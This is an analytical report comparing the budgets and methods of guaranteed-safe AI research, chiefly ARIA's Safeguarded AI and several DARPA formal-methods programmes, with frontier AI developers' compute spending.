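# Funding and Talent for Guaranteed-Safe AI Research Compared with Frontier AI Development

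## What guaranteed-safe AI research is and how its funding can be counted

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which a verifier proves, relative to a mathematical model of the world, that an AI system meets a formal safety specification. The term comes from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The approach borrows from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets its specification. Engineers already use these techniques on aircraft controllers and medical-device software. Applying them to AI is newer and harder, and few funders have paid for it.

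Most of the money in AI goes instead to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and spending, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, these companies checked their models mainly by having testers try to provoke bad behaviour, then correcting what the testers found. They argued that testers can miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users still got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof can cover every input, but only under the assumptions it is based on.

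### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a neural network sets, minute by minute, how much power a grid draws from batteries and gas plants, and its only safety requirement is to keep the grid's frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment the system acts in. For the grid, it would contain equations for how frequency responds to supply and demand, plus the disturbances the controller may face, such as a power station going offline. The modellers can allow every pattern of demand within stated bounds and require the proof to hold for all of them, so the model need not predict exactly when people will use electricity. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give, from no model at all, through a trained black-box simulator, to models fully audited by human experts or verified against the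 laws of physics.

The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the grid, it is that the frequency never leaves the band. Other requirements are harder to specify. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful advice" that a verifier could use to prove a chatbot never gives any, and a rough substitute may fail once a capable system optimises against it.

The verifier supplies the guarantee that the controller meets the specification within the world model. For a neural controller this often means finding a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the property. Write *x* for the state of the grid, and look for a function *V* and a number *c* that satisfy three conditions:

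- the grid starts in a state where *V(x)* ≤ *c*;
- every state with *V(x)* ≤ *c* has its frequency inside the band;
- from any such state, after the controller's action and any disturbance in the world model, the next state also has *V* ≤ *c*.

If all three hold, the frequency can never leave the band, because no permitted step leads out of the safe region. Finding a suitable *V* may take an enormous search, but Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI* that checking one takes far less work. AI can therefore search for *V*, and a small trusted program can check the result.

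For formal proofs, that program is a proof checker, which checks each step of a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker. People then need to understand the checker, but not the proof or the AI that produced it.

A safety proof still requires trust in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proven safe over *n* steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for the year is only about 59%, compared with about 99.95% if ε is one in a billion. The cost of a guarantee therefore includes spending on modelling as well as on proofs.

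The paper's definition covers full formal proofs, reliable upper limits on the probability of harm, and, in harder cases, estimates that converge on such a limit as computing increases. This breadth affects which grants count as part of the field.

### Why the size of the budget matters

A developer can save money, at least at first, by skipping the proof that a system is safe. Guaranteed-safe AI research rests on the hope that bounded, verified AI will become useful enough, soon enough, that nobody needs unconstrained systems for the same work. The potential savings on Britain's electricity grid give some reason for this hope. Balancing the grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3, according to *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), published by ARIA, a British public research funder. A verified controller that cut this cost by 1% would save £70 million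 a year, more than the £59 million ARIA set aside for its four-year programme.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the expense could be a one-off. Once researchers have good specifications and scalable verification methods, checking the next AI system should cost much less, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new model. But somebody has to pay for the specifications and methods first, and whether they arrive soon enough depends on how fast the unverified alternatives improve, which is why this report compares the two sides' budgets.

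### What to compare with what

Published figures for guaranteed-safe AI research and frontier AI development rarely measure the same thing. ARIA's £59 million is the total budget set aside for the programme's whole life. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to £14.75 million a year. Ammann dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, and over those three and a half years the average would be nearer £17 million. The lower figure is the one to compare with a company's yearly costs because it follows ARIA's own description, but it is an average, and actual spending in any given year may differ.

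It is also safest to record the money each funder has awarded and to label any budget or open call as such. ARIA planned a competition for machine-learning teams but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann says that the £18 million earmarked for that work went to the programme's software tools instead, so adding up announcements would count it twice. In May 2026 ARIA still had part of the applications budget to allocate, so it had awarded less than the headline figure.

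All conversions from sterling use a rate of $1.30 to the pound. That was roughly the market rate on 4 December 2026, when the pound recovered from a twelve-month low near $1.292, according to Currency News UK's *Pound-to-Dollar Forecast* (2026). The choice of day makes little difference. ARIA's £59 million is $76.7 million at the December rate, or about $19.2 million a year. It is $79.6 million at $1.3498, the Federal Reserve's official rate for 7 August, as listed in FRED's *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate (DEXUSUK)* (2026).

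The largest figures in news about frontier AI development are usually purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy computing in future years. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus of November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Not every contract is binding, either. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven of the company's infrastructure deals, worth $630 billion in total, and found that 70% by value were non-cancellable. By comparison, Anthropic incurred $5.6 billion in computing costs in the second quarter of 2026.

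Even the actual cost of compute includes both research, meaning experiments and training, and serving customers. The cost of serving customers grows with sales, which help pay for it, so spending on research compute is more comparable to a research grant. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which it treats as research compute, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Research was about 60% of the total. Estimates for a single finished model would leave out most research spending, because Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of research compute spending at the three companies it compared.

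The reported costs of serving customers are hard to compare between companies. When a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all of the revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from such sales of its own models and did not pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Under these two methods, companies doing identical business would have reported very different costs.

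The table compares one company with one programme, and only the choice of company figure changes from row to row.

| Anthropic figure | Amount | Multiple of ARIA's average year ($19.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| All purchase and lease obligations, to 2045 | $900.9 billion | about 47,000 |
| Obligations due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | about 3,700 |
| Compute cost in the second quarter of 2026, times four | $22.4 billion | about 1,200 |
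| Research compute in 2025 | $4.1 billion | about 210 |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison of research effort in the table, though it is out of date for a company growing this fast and leaves out the company's salaries. ARIA's funding does pay for researchers and engineers, so with salaries counted on both sides, the gap was somewhat wider than 210 even in 2025.

Spending by the whole AI industry would also be a poor measure of frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

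### Core, adjacent and enabling money

The funding total for guaranteed-safe AI research depends on what counts as part of the field. Core funding pays for proofs about AI systems and what they control, such as the grid controller. Adjacent funding pays for formal methods on ordinary software, or for alignment theory, the mathematical study of whether AI systems will pursue the goals their designers intended. Enabling funding pays for AI that writes proofs, whatever the proofs are about. Most projects are easy to classify, but three kinds are not.

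One is a verified firewall written by AI. David Dalrymple, who then directed ARIA's programme, named a firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control, that once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the open internet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports calling this core, since its examples include an AI "software engineer" that rewrites old programs with proofs that they are free of bugs. But the theorem would be about network traffic, and would be the same if a person had written the code. If AI authorship were enough to make a project core, nearly all software verification would count as core as AI took over programming. It is better to class the firewall as adjacent unless its job is to confine an AI system, in which case the proof limits what that system can reach.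 This use of "core" is narrower than the paper's.

An AI that proves mathematical theorems counts as enabling research because it may also be able to prove things about a controller, even if the theorems themselves make no AI system safer. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a way to train one in which language models translate the mathematical literature into formal statements, a prover tries to prove them, and each success becomes training data for both. Frontier developers want this ability for their own models, and Dalrymple expected them to use ARIA's open-source tools to develop it. If 1% of Anthropic's 2025 research compute had gone to formal proof (an invented share), that would be $41 million, about twice ARIA's yearly average. Counting that money as funding for guaranteed-safe AI would put it on both sides of the comparison. Enabling funding should therefore be listed separately and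 exclude frontier developers' own spending.

The hardest of the three cases is a grant for alignment theory without machine-checked proofs, such as a mathematician's proof on paper that a certain class of learning algorithms converges on safe behaviour. The lack of a proof checker doesn't by itself exclude the grant, because the definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows probability bounds and convergence results. But such a grant usually lacks a particular system, with a world model and a specification to check it against, so it counts as adjacent. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly distinguish guaranteed-safe AI from computational learning theory, which also derives formal guarantees about learning algorithms but typically for narrow measures of performance. A theory grant counts as core if it produces a working part of a guarantee, such as a language for writing specifications or a bound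 that a verifier can compute for a given controller. ARIA's theory projects meet this test because they aim to produce a common mathematical language for models, specifications and certificates.

These decisions change the total by amounts that matter in a small field. ARIA's original plan included £18 million for machine learning to produce AI systems that could use the programme's proof tools, which makes that money enabling. Including it raises the programme's value from £41 million ($53.3 million) to £59 million ($76.7 million), an increase of 44%. Under the revised plan, the £18 million supports tools for verifying software and hardware as well as for controlling physical systems. Some of it is therefore core and some adjacent, but it can't be split cleanly because the same tools serve both purposes. The practical choice is to count all £59 million as core and treat that figure as an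 upper limit. Even a single alignment-theory grant of $2 million a year would add a tenth to ARIA's yearly average.

The same choices matter less when the comparison is with frontier AI development. If a broader boundary doubled the yearly total from $19.2 million, the multiple in the table's bottom row would fall from about 210 to about 107. Replacing Anthropic's research compute with its total obligations raises the multiple 220-fold.

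## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its £59 million

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public body that Parliament created to fund research at the edge of what is technically possible. It gives each of its programmes between £10 million and £100 million, according to ARIA's *Funding*, so Safeguarded AI's £59 million is a mid-sized budget. Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another. Some of that money will go to provable security guarantees, but the figures below cover only Safeguarded AI.

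Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI and was its first programme director, the role responsible for selecting projects. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, joined as scientific director. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist under Dalrymple, had become programme director.

The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier to keep other AI agents within proven limits. ARIA hoped that working examples in areas like the electricity grid would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

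### What ARIA offered, area by area

The table gives the sum that ARIA advertised in each call for proposals, not what it later awarded.

| Area | Sum offered | Projects | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million | 22 | 15 active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
| Software platform and interfaces | £14.2 million | 3–6 expected | Fully funded by May 2026 |
| Social questions | £3.4 million | 6 | Fully funded by May 2026 |
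| Machine learning, planning grants | £1 million | Up to 5 | Awarded in 2025 |
| Machine learning, main grant | £18 million | 1 planned | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, pilots | £5.4 million | 9 | Due to end in March 2026 |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | 2–4 planned | Replaced by the cybersecurity call |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | 3–6 builders and 1 attacker planned | Open, with no awards announced by December 2026 |

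ARIA began with the £3.5 million for theory. It lists 22 funded projects, which would average about £159,000 each if it awarded the whole sum. Most of the project leads work at universities. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is studying how to certify AI agents formally, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham is developing certificates for requirements on how a system behaves over time. Together the projects are to define their common mathematical language in one dissertation-length document.

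The platform teams turn that language into software. In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million for a "backend" and user interfaces. The backend would store models and specifications, track every change to them and check several kinds of proof. The interfaces would let an engineer write a specification with an AI assistant, or look for mistakes in one. ARIA planned for the work to start in June 2025 and last 27 months for the backend and 30 for the interfaces. It could stop a project at a review after a year. It ruled out any proposal whose idea of AI safety lacked formal, quantitative guarantees.

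ARIA offered a further £3.4 million to social scientists, lawyers and political theorists to work on questions that no proof can settle, such as who decides how much risk of a blackout is acceptable. It chose six teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, for example, is working on how to combine many people's preferences about safety into one specification. The grants could last up to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration*, and ARIA planned at the time to fund a later study of the programme's effects on society.

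In August 2024, ARIA offered £5.4 million for applications and expected to fund about ten teams. It funded nine, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. To prepare for later proofs, the pilot teams had to find out what customers needed, gather data or simulators, and write a series of increasingly difficult test problems by hand. One Oxford project concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that will join Britain's grid. Its researchers think AI agents could coordinate these devices, but grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees.

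ARIA planned to choose two to four application areas for a second phase and to have a product or a real trial running in each by the end of 2027. The budget for this phase is £8.4 million in the call document's summary and £8.2 million further on. With the higher figure, the original plan adds up to £53.9 million, leaving £5.1 million of the £59 million outside these calls.

### The cancelled £18 million grant

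Machine learning was the largest item in the original plan. One organisation was to adapt frontier models to four jobs:

- turning expert knowledge into formal world models;
- drawing reliable conclusions from those models;
- checking whether a proposed action meets its specification;
- training controllers that perform well and also pass the check, each with a more cautious backup controller that takes over when a check fails.

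ARIA wanted this work to answer a common objection to guaranteed-safe AI. Sceptics say that even if people could specify safety in the real world, training a system that provably meets the specification would cost too much to be competitive.

The competition had two stages. In April 2025 ARIA offered £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. It warned that it might not award the main grant to anyone. In June ARIA invited proposals for the £18 million, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. Teams that had not received a planning grant could also apply.

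The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, so a company or university could take part only through a separate non-profit. It also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders, which would have given the new organisation at least £21.6 million. Applicants had up to ten pages for their technical plans and up to forty for governance, finance and security. ARIA emphasised these because the same machine learning could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It wanted a board able to hold back results and security strong enough to stop them leaking.

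Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select no team. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised they could withdraw so late, but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved the decision. ARIA published this account on 28 November 2025.

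Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Every new model over the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had also exceeded expectations for four or five models in a row. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop, which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

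He forecast before the deadline that no team would win, and the reason he gave was the falling value of the work. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that the applicants were poor. It also doesn't show that ARIA had found a cheaper way to do the four jobs itself. The programme instead came to depend on frontier developers for abilities it had planned to pay for.

The cancellation also left the programme's tools without a planned maintainer. Under the original timetable, the platform teams were to hand their finished code in August or September 2027 to the new non-profit, which would then maintain it. Ammann's 2026 plan describes the upkeep of the tools after the programme ends as an open question.

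### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann set out the revised programme in a new thesis, the document in which ARIA explains a programme's aims and the reasons for them. She wrote that the faster progress of frontier AI had led ARIA to move the £18 million into the programme's tools, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

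The purpose of the research changed when hope for an early agreement was lost. In 2024 a verified grid controller was meant to be useful in itself and to support the case for a particular way of deploying powerful AI worldwide. The 2026 thesis instead starts from the problem that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can check it. Ammann still wants guarantees for AI that controls physical systems, and names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. But the programme no longer relies on those demonstrations to win support for a global rule.

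She also renumbered the technical areas, so the older documents are easy to misread. Technical Area 1, formerly "Scaffolding", became "Tooling" and still covers theory, the platform, interfaces and social questions. Technical Area 2 covered machine learning until the cancellation and now covers applications, formerly Technical Area 3.

The planned tools differ from existing proof software mainly in scale. Existing software was built for people working on a few text files at a time. Ammann wants a database in which large numbers of AI agents can work on the same proof in parallel, each with its own copy. The database would accept a theorem only with a proof that the proof checker had approved, and it would record failed attempts. For a neural network that controls a power grid, it would store the world model, the certificate and any counterexample that defeated an earlier version, so that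 agents could use the certificate and counterexample in their next search.

If agents write the proofs, the remaining errors are most likely to be in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to judge. The interface teams are therefore working on ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann wants a small human team to be able to direct and audit a much larger group of agents.

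### The cybersecurity call

The first applications under the new thesis are in cybersecurity, which ARIA had left out two years earlier. ARIA said in its August 2024 call for applications that verified software would suit a simplified gatekeeper very well, but excluded it because AI researchers already considered such software possible and valuable, whereas the agency exists to change people's minds about what is possible. It instead invited software verification companies to get in touch about problems in controlling physical systems.

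By 2026 AI had become much better at finding flaws in software, and ARIA thought it might also make proofs easy enough to produce that developers could use them to remove whole classes of flaws. An American defence programme, HACMS, had already shown that verified software could withstand determined attack. On 20 May Ammann opened a £20 million funding call to find out whether AI could make such software practical on a large scale.

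The call offers £2.5–3.5 million each to three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify software, and £2–3 million to one independent "Red Team", which attacks it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets its specification. The Red Team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to break the component. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results and chooses its next target.

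The attacks are necessary because a correct proof can still rest on an incomplete specification, or on a list of threats that omits the one an attacker uses. One of ARIA's suggested targets involves private networks built on WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. Many organisations connect their computers through such networks, and a control program decides which devices may join and which others they can reach. A Blue Team could prove that only authorised devices ever learn about, or get access to, the machines that the organisation's policy allows them to use. The proof would have to hold when a device joins, changes its keys or loses its access. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system identified each device correctly at the start, so it would not cover an attacker who could fake an identity.

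Much of the money will go on computing. ARIA expects a Blue Team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. A team that started in September 2026 and completed seven cycles by November 2027 could spend £1.4 million this way, which is between 40% and 56% of its grant. The team would own the software but would have to publish its specifications and proofs, so that outsiders could inspect them.

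ARIA set a first application deadline of 1 July, promised decisions by 31 July and planned for work to begin on 1 September. On 3 December it had not yet named the winners, and said it would announce them in the coming months. It may already have chosen some teams, since its rolling call is now open only to Blue Teams. Another deadline passed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*. ARIA had yet to confirm the date of the next deadline, and it reserves the right to make no awards in any round.

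### Yearly rate, purpose and unspent money

ARIA offered £27.5 million in the calls for theory, the platform, social questions, planning grants and pilots. Adding the £18 million that moved to tools and the £20 million for cybersecurity brings the total to £65.5 million, which is £6.5 million more than the £59 million ARIA still gives as the programme's budget. ARIA may have awarded less than it offered in the earlier calls, or it may be using some of the £18 million for the cybersecurity work. If it spent the full amounts on the tools and the earlier calls, £13.5 million would remain for cybersecurity, enough for the Red Team and three or four Blue Teams, which is within the range ARIA planned.

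Spending also rises late in the programme, which the average of £14.75 million a year doesn't show. Before the platform teams' planned start in June 2025, the only research calls under way were those for theory, social questions and pilots, worth £12.3 million in total over their full terms. The platform grants come to about £6 million a year, and the cybersecurity money would add £16 million a year if ARIA awards all of it for the planned 15 months. Together they come to £22 million ($28.6 million) a year, about one and a half times the programme's average, before any extra money for tools. A comparison with a frontier developer's spending in 2027 should allow for this rise.

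The shared tools make it harder to tell how much of the programme pays for proofs about AI behaviour. The clearest cases are theory and the application pilots, which together come to £8.9 million, or 15% of the budget. Up to £20 million, or 34%, goes to cybersecurity, nearly all of it for proofs about software, even where the software runs an AI model. For instance, ARIA would like teams to protect the computers that serve AI models, but a proof that nobody can steal a model's weights does not limit what the model does. The remaining £30.1 million, or 51%, covers the shared tools, social questions and planning grants.

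Counting the whole £59 million as core funding therefore overstates the total after the change of course. Excluding the cybersecurity call lowers the upper limit to £39 million, or an average of £9.75 million ($12.7 million) a year over four years. Counting only theory and the pilots gives a lower limit of £2.2 million ($2.9 million) a year. The true figure depends on how much researchers eventually use the shared platform on AI systems.

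ARIA had not publicly assigned any of the £20 million by early December 2026, so as much as a third of the programme's budget had no named recipient. Ammann's call allows projects of 10 to 15 months that finish by the end of November 2027, so a ten-month project would have to start by about 1 February 2027. If the next cut-off comes three months after the last one and selection takes two months, as ARIA planned for the first round, new teams would start around the end of March, with eight months left. ARIA would have to accept shorter projects, extend the programme or leave some of the money unspent. Ammann has also raised the possibility of another call in 2027, which would have the same end date.

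## DARPA and other United States public programmes

DARPA, the research agency of the United States military, ran HACMS, the programme that showed verified software could withstand determined attack. It was funding formal methods a decade before Britain created ARIA, which is partly modelled on DARPA. DARPA's budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $4.322 billion, and the president asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. Only a small part of this money goes to proofs, most of them about ordinary software.

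### How DARPA pays for research

Each DARPA programme has a manager, usually a specialist who joins the agency for a few years. The manager sets a technical goal, invites proposals, chooses several teams from companies and universities, and pays them for a fixed term, normally in phases. DARPA calls these teams "performers". Funding stops when the term ends, and the results go unused unless a branch of the military or a company adopts them.

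The Defense Department reports programme costs in the justification books it sends to Congress with each yearly budget request. The books divide DARPA's money into broad "program elements", then projects, then programmes. Each programme has a short description and three sums, for the past, current and coming fiscal years. American fiscal years run from October to September and are named for the year in which they end. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2013) lists $8.25 million for HACMS in fiscal 2012, $16.1 million in 2013 and $23.1 million in 2014. Only the first sum is for a finished year. The other two are requests, so the best figure for any year tends to appear two years later.

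These budget lines don't show how much each performer received. Award notices list one team and its grant, but not the cost of the whole programme. Adding awards to a programme's budget line would count the same money twice.

DARPA's spending became harder to track in 2026, when the agency rearranged its budget. It requested nothing for the program element that once held HACMS because the work had moved to new elements, according to *Information & Communications Technology*, a page from HigherGov, a company that compiles government spending data. DARPA requested $360.5 million for one of the new elements, which covers both AI assurance and AI-driven mathematics. But HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* lists quantum technology, new materials and safer field anaesthesia under the same element, so the total does not show how much DARPA spends on proofs.

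### HACMS, 2012–2017

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme aimed to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote hacking. Kathleen Fisher, who later became chief executive of ARIA, presented it to prospective bidders on 21 February 2012, at the event announced in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) give the fullest account in *The HACMS program*. They had an interest in the programme's success, since Fisher had presented it and Launchbury had directed the DARPA office responsible for such work.

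DARPA took the risk because researchers had already verified two difficult pieces of software: CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, and seL4, a small operating-system core that can keep programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. The proof that seL4's code matches its specification had taken 11 person-years, plus nine more for tools and methods. HACMS started from these results, so its budget understates the cost of reaching the same point from scratch.

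The researchers developed each technique on an open-source vehicle that everyone could inspect, and specialists with access to a paired, restricted vehicle then applied it there. The aircraft pair consisted of a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's restricted Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

A Red Team of professional security testers attacked the vehicles before anyone had improved them. The testers had six weeks, all the documentation and the full source code, and they found serious flaws in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

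The programme then ran in three phases of 18 months. In the first, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including its flight controls, in a new programming language that rules out the memory errors many attackers exploit. They proved that:

- the software is free of such memory errors;
- it discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
- every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

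The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and almost all of the original functions. After 16 months the Red Team got another six weeks with the source code and design documents, but this time it could not break in.

The second phase dealt with a more realistic problem, since most vehicles contain some unverified software and replacing all of it would cost too much. The researchers put an unverified camera application on the quadcopter's mission computer and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way.

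Besides trying to break in remotely, the Red Team now had full administrator rights over the part of the computer that ran the camera application, so it could install any code there. In six weeks, the team neither broke in from outside nor escaped from that part of the computer, and it could not disrupt either vehicle's flight. In one test, it launched an attack from on board the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

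In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software when the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. The geofence kept the Little Bird inside the area even when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera arrived with it already installed.

The failed attacks are good evidence for the properties that the researchers proved, but weaker evidence of security in general. The Red Team was not allowed to touch the vehicles or attack their hardware, and the proofs assumed that the hardware worked. An attacker could still jam the quadcopter's radio, because the third property covers only messages that arrive. Fisher and colleagues also describe a stress test of C compilers in which other researchers found mistakes even in CompCert, in a part that its proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware.

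The table gives HACMS's budget from the 2013 book and the one that DARPA published in February 2015.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $8.3 million | Actual |
| 2013 | $16.1 million | Request |
| 2014 | $23.9 million | Actual |
| 2015 | $24.0 million | Estimate for the current year |
| 2016 | $34.5 million | Request |
| Total | $106.7 million | |

HACMS funding averaged $21.3 million a year, slightly more than ARIA's $19.2 million for Safeguarded AI even before adjusting for inflation. HACMS probably cost more than the total, since its three 18-month phases began in the second half of 2012 and would have run into 2017. The money also covered work beyond aircraft, as DARPA planned to have rebuilt much of the software in an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car by 2016.

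HACMS is therefore some evidence that a small budget can produce strong guarantees. But its researchers had an easier problem than ARIA's, because they could define memory errors and invalid messages exactly, and people had written the flight software. For that reason, HACMS counts as adjacent work. Its geofence comes closest to guaranteed-safe AI, because a similar monitor could limit where a vehicle goes even if a neural network were flying it.

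### Later programmes for ordinary software

Fisher and colleagues concluded that researchers should write software and its proof together, because verifying a finished program is much harder. The military, however, depends on a great deal of old code that it can't afford to rewrite. In 2020 DARPA sought proposals for V-SPELLS, a programme to replace such software piece by piece with verified parts. DARPA said existing methods were a poor fit because they assumed that engineers were starting from scratch and already had a formal specification, which old programs seldom have. FedScoop's *DARPA wants a new way to upgrade old code* put the programme's cost at $40 million.

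HACMS also depended on specialists, many with doctorates in formal methods. PROVERS, which DARPA opened in 2023, is meant to let ordinary software developers do some of this work. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes "proof engineering" as a young discipline that should help developers build critical military software free of certain classes of flaw. A developer who changes a program usually has to repair its proof too, so tools that make these repairs routine could save more labour than one exceptionally difficult proof would.

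DARPA has since set up the *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator* to move existing techniques into use. It is based on the view that the technology to remove many exploitable flaws is already available, while military systems still rely on security standards developed over the past 30 years. All of this work is adjacent to guaranteed-safe AI research, since it would prove nothing about an AI system's decisions.

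### Programmes for AI systems

DARPA turned to learned components with Assured Autonomy, a four-year programme announced in 2017. A vehicle that learns from data can meet situations its designers never tested, so the researchers looked for ways to keep checking its safety after it entered service. The programme therefore counts as core and is the nearest American forerunner of ARIA's work on AI controllers. It ended too early to affect the yearly totals below.

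Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) has the clearest funding record. DARPA's *ANSR* calls for AI that combines learning from data with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. A neural network might recognise a vehicle in an image, while a symbolic component checks whether the rules allow a drone to approach it. Engineers can examine and verify explicit rules far more easily than the numbers inside a network.

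Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), which draws on the Defense Department's June 2025 budget book, lists ANSR's budget as $9.6 million for 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026, a total of $46.6 million. Forecast International thinks the fall in 2026 partly reflects a budget reorganisation and probably means the programme was almost finished. SRI, a Californian research institute and one of the programme's performers, lists an award of $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. This is included in the four-year total and makes up about 12% of it.

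This report counts ANSR as core, which is somewhat generous because DARPA wanted evidence that systems were safe and robust, and such evidence can come from tests and simulations as well as proofs. The budget line doesn't separate spending on proofs from spending on tests and simulations.

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) began a little later and is harder to classify. Its researchers want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will fail. Most of AIQ is adjacent to guaranteed-safe AI research, like computational learning theory, because the guarantees concern performance rather than a safety specification. HigherGov's summary of the 2026 request gives no separate figure for AIQ and lists AI assurance as part of the $360.5 million element.

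In February 2026, DARPA opened CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which continues ANSR's line of work. Funded teams are to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that the whole system's conclusions can be checked. Possible uses include military planning, medical decisions about patients with several conditions, and supply chains. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the first phase covers theory and early experiments, and the second extends the methods to more kinds of AI. DARPA pays teams as they reach milestones, such as a demonstration or a joint hackathon.

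CLARA is core, but its grants are small, with a maximum of $2 million over 24 months according to a guide for applicants (Almeida, 2026). DARPA (2026) told applicants that the grant must cover computing and that it did not expect to supply foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. ARIA, by contrast, would let one of its cybersecurity teams spend up to £1.4 million ($1.8 million) on computing alone over seven cycles. A CLARA team that spent that much on frontier models would have about $200,000 of the maximum grant left for salaries and other costs.

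DICE, another programme from 2026, concerns keeping large groups of AI agents under control without a central commander. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026) lists formal methods as one of four research areas, along with decentralised AI, control theory and game theory. DARPA accepted proposals until 25 August. Some of DICE may be core, but there is no good basis yet for estimating what share. The count excludes AI Forge, a planned university programme. It would pay $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and adversarial robustness, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). These subjects are part of AI safety, but they don't normally involve formal guarantees.

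DARPA's enabling programme is expMath, short for Exponentiating Mathematics. DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow’s breakthroughs* (2025) called for an AI "coauthor" that would greatly speed up mathematical research. Work was due to start on 1 January 2026 and last 36 months, with a review every six months. HigherGov's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) reported that DARPA expected to make several awards but had not disclosed their value.

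Commercial models may acquire ExpMath's planned abilities before the programme can deliver them. The same risk led ARIA to cancel its £18 million machine-learning grant, but ExpMath's half-yearly reviews give DARPA chances to change course.

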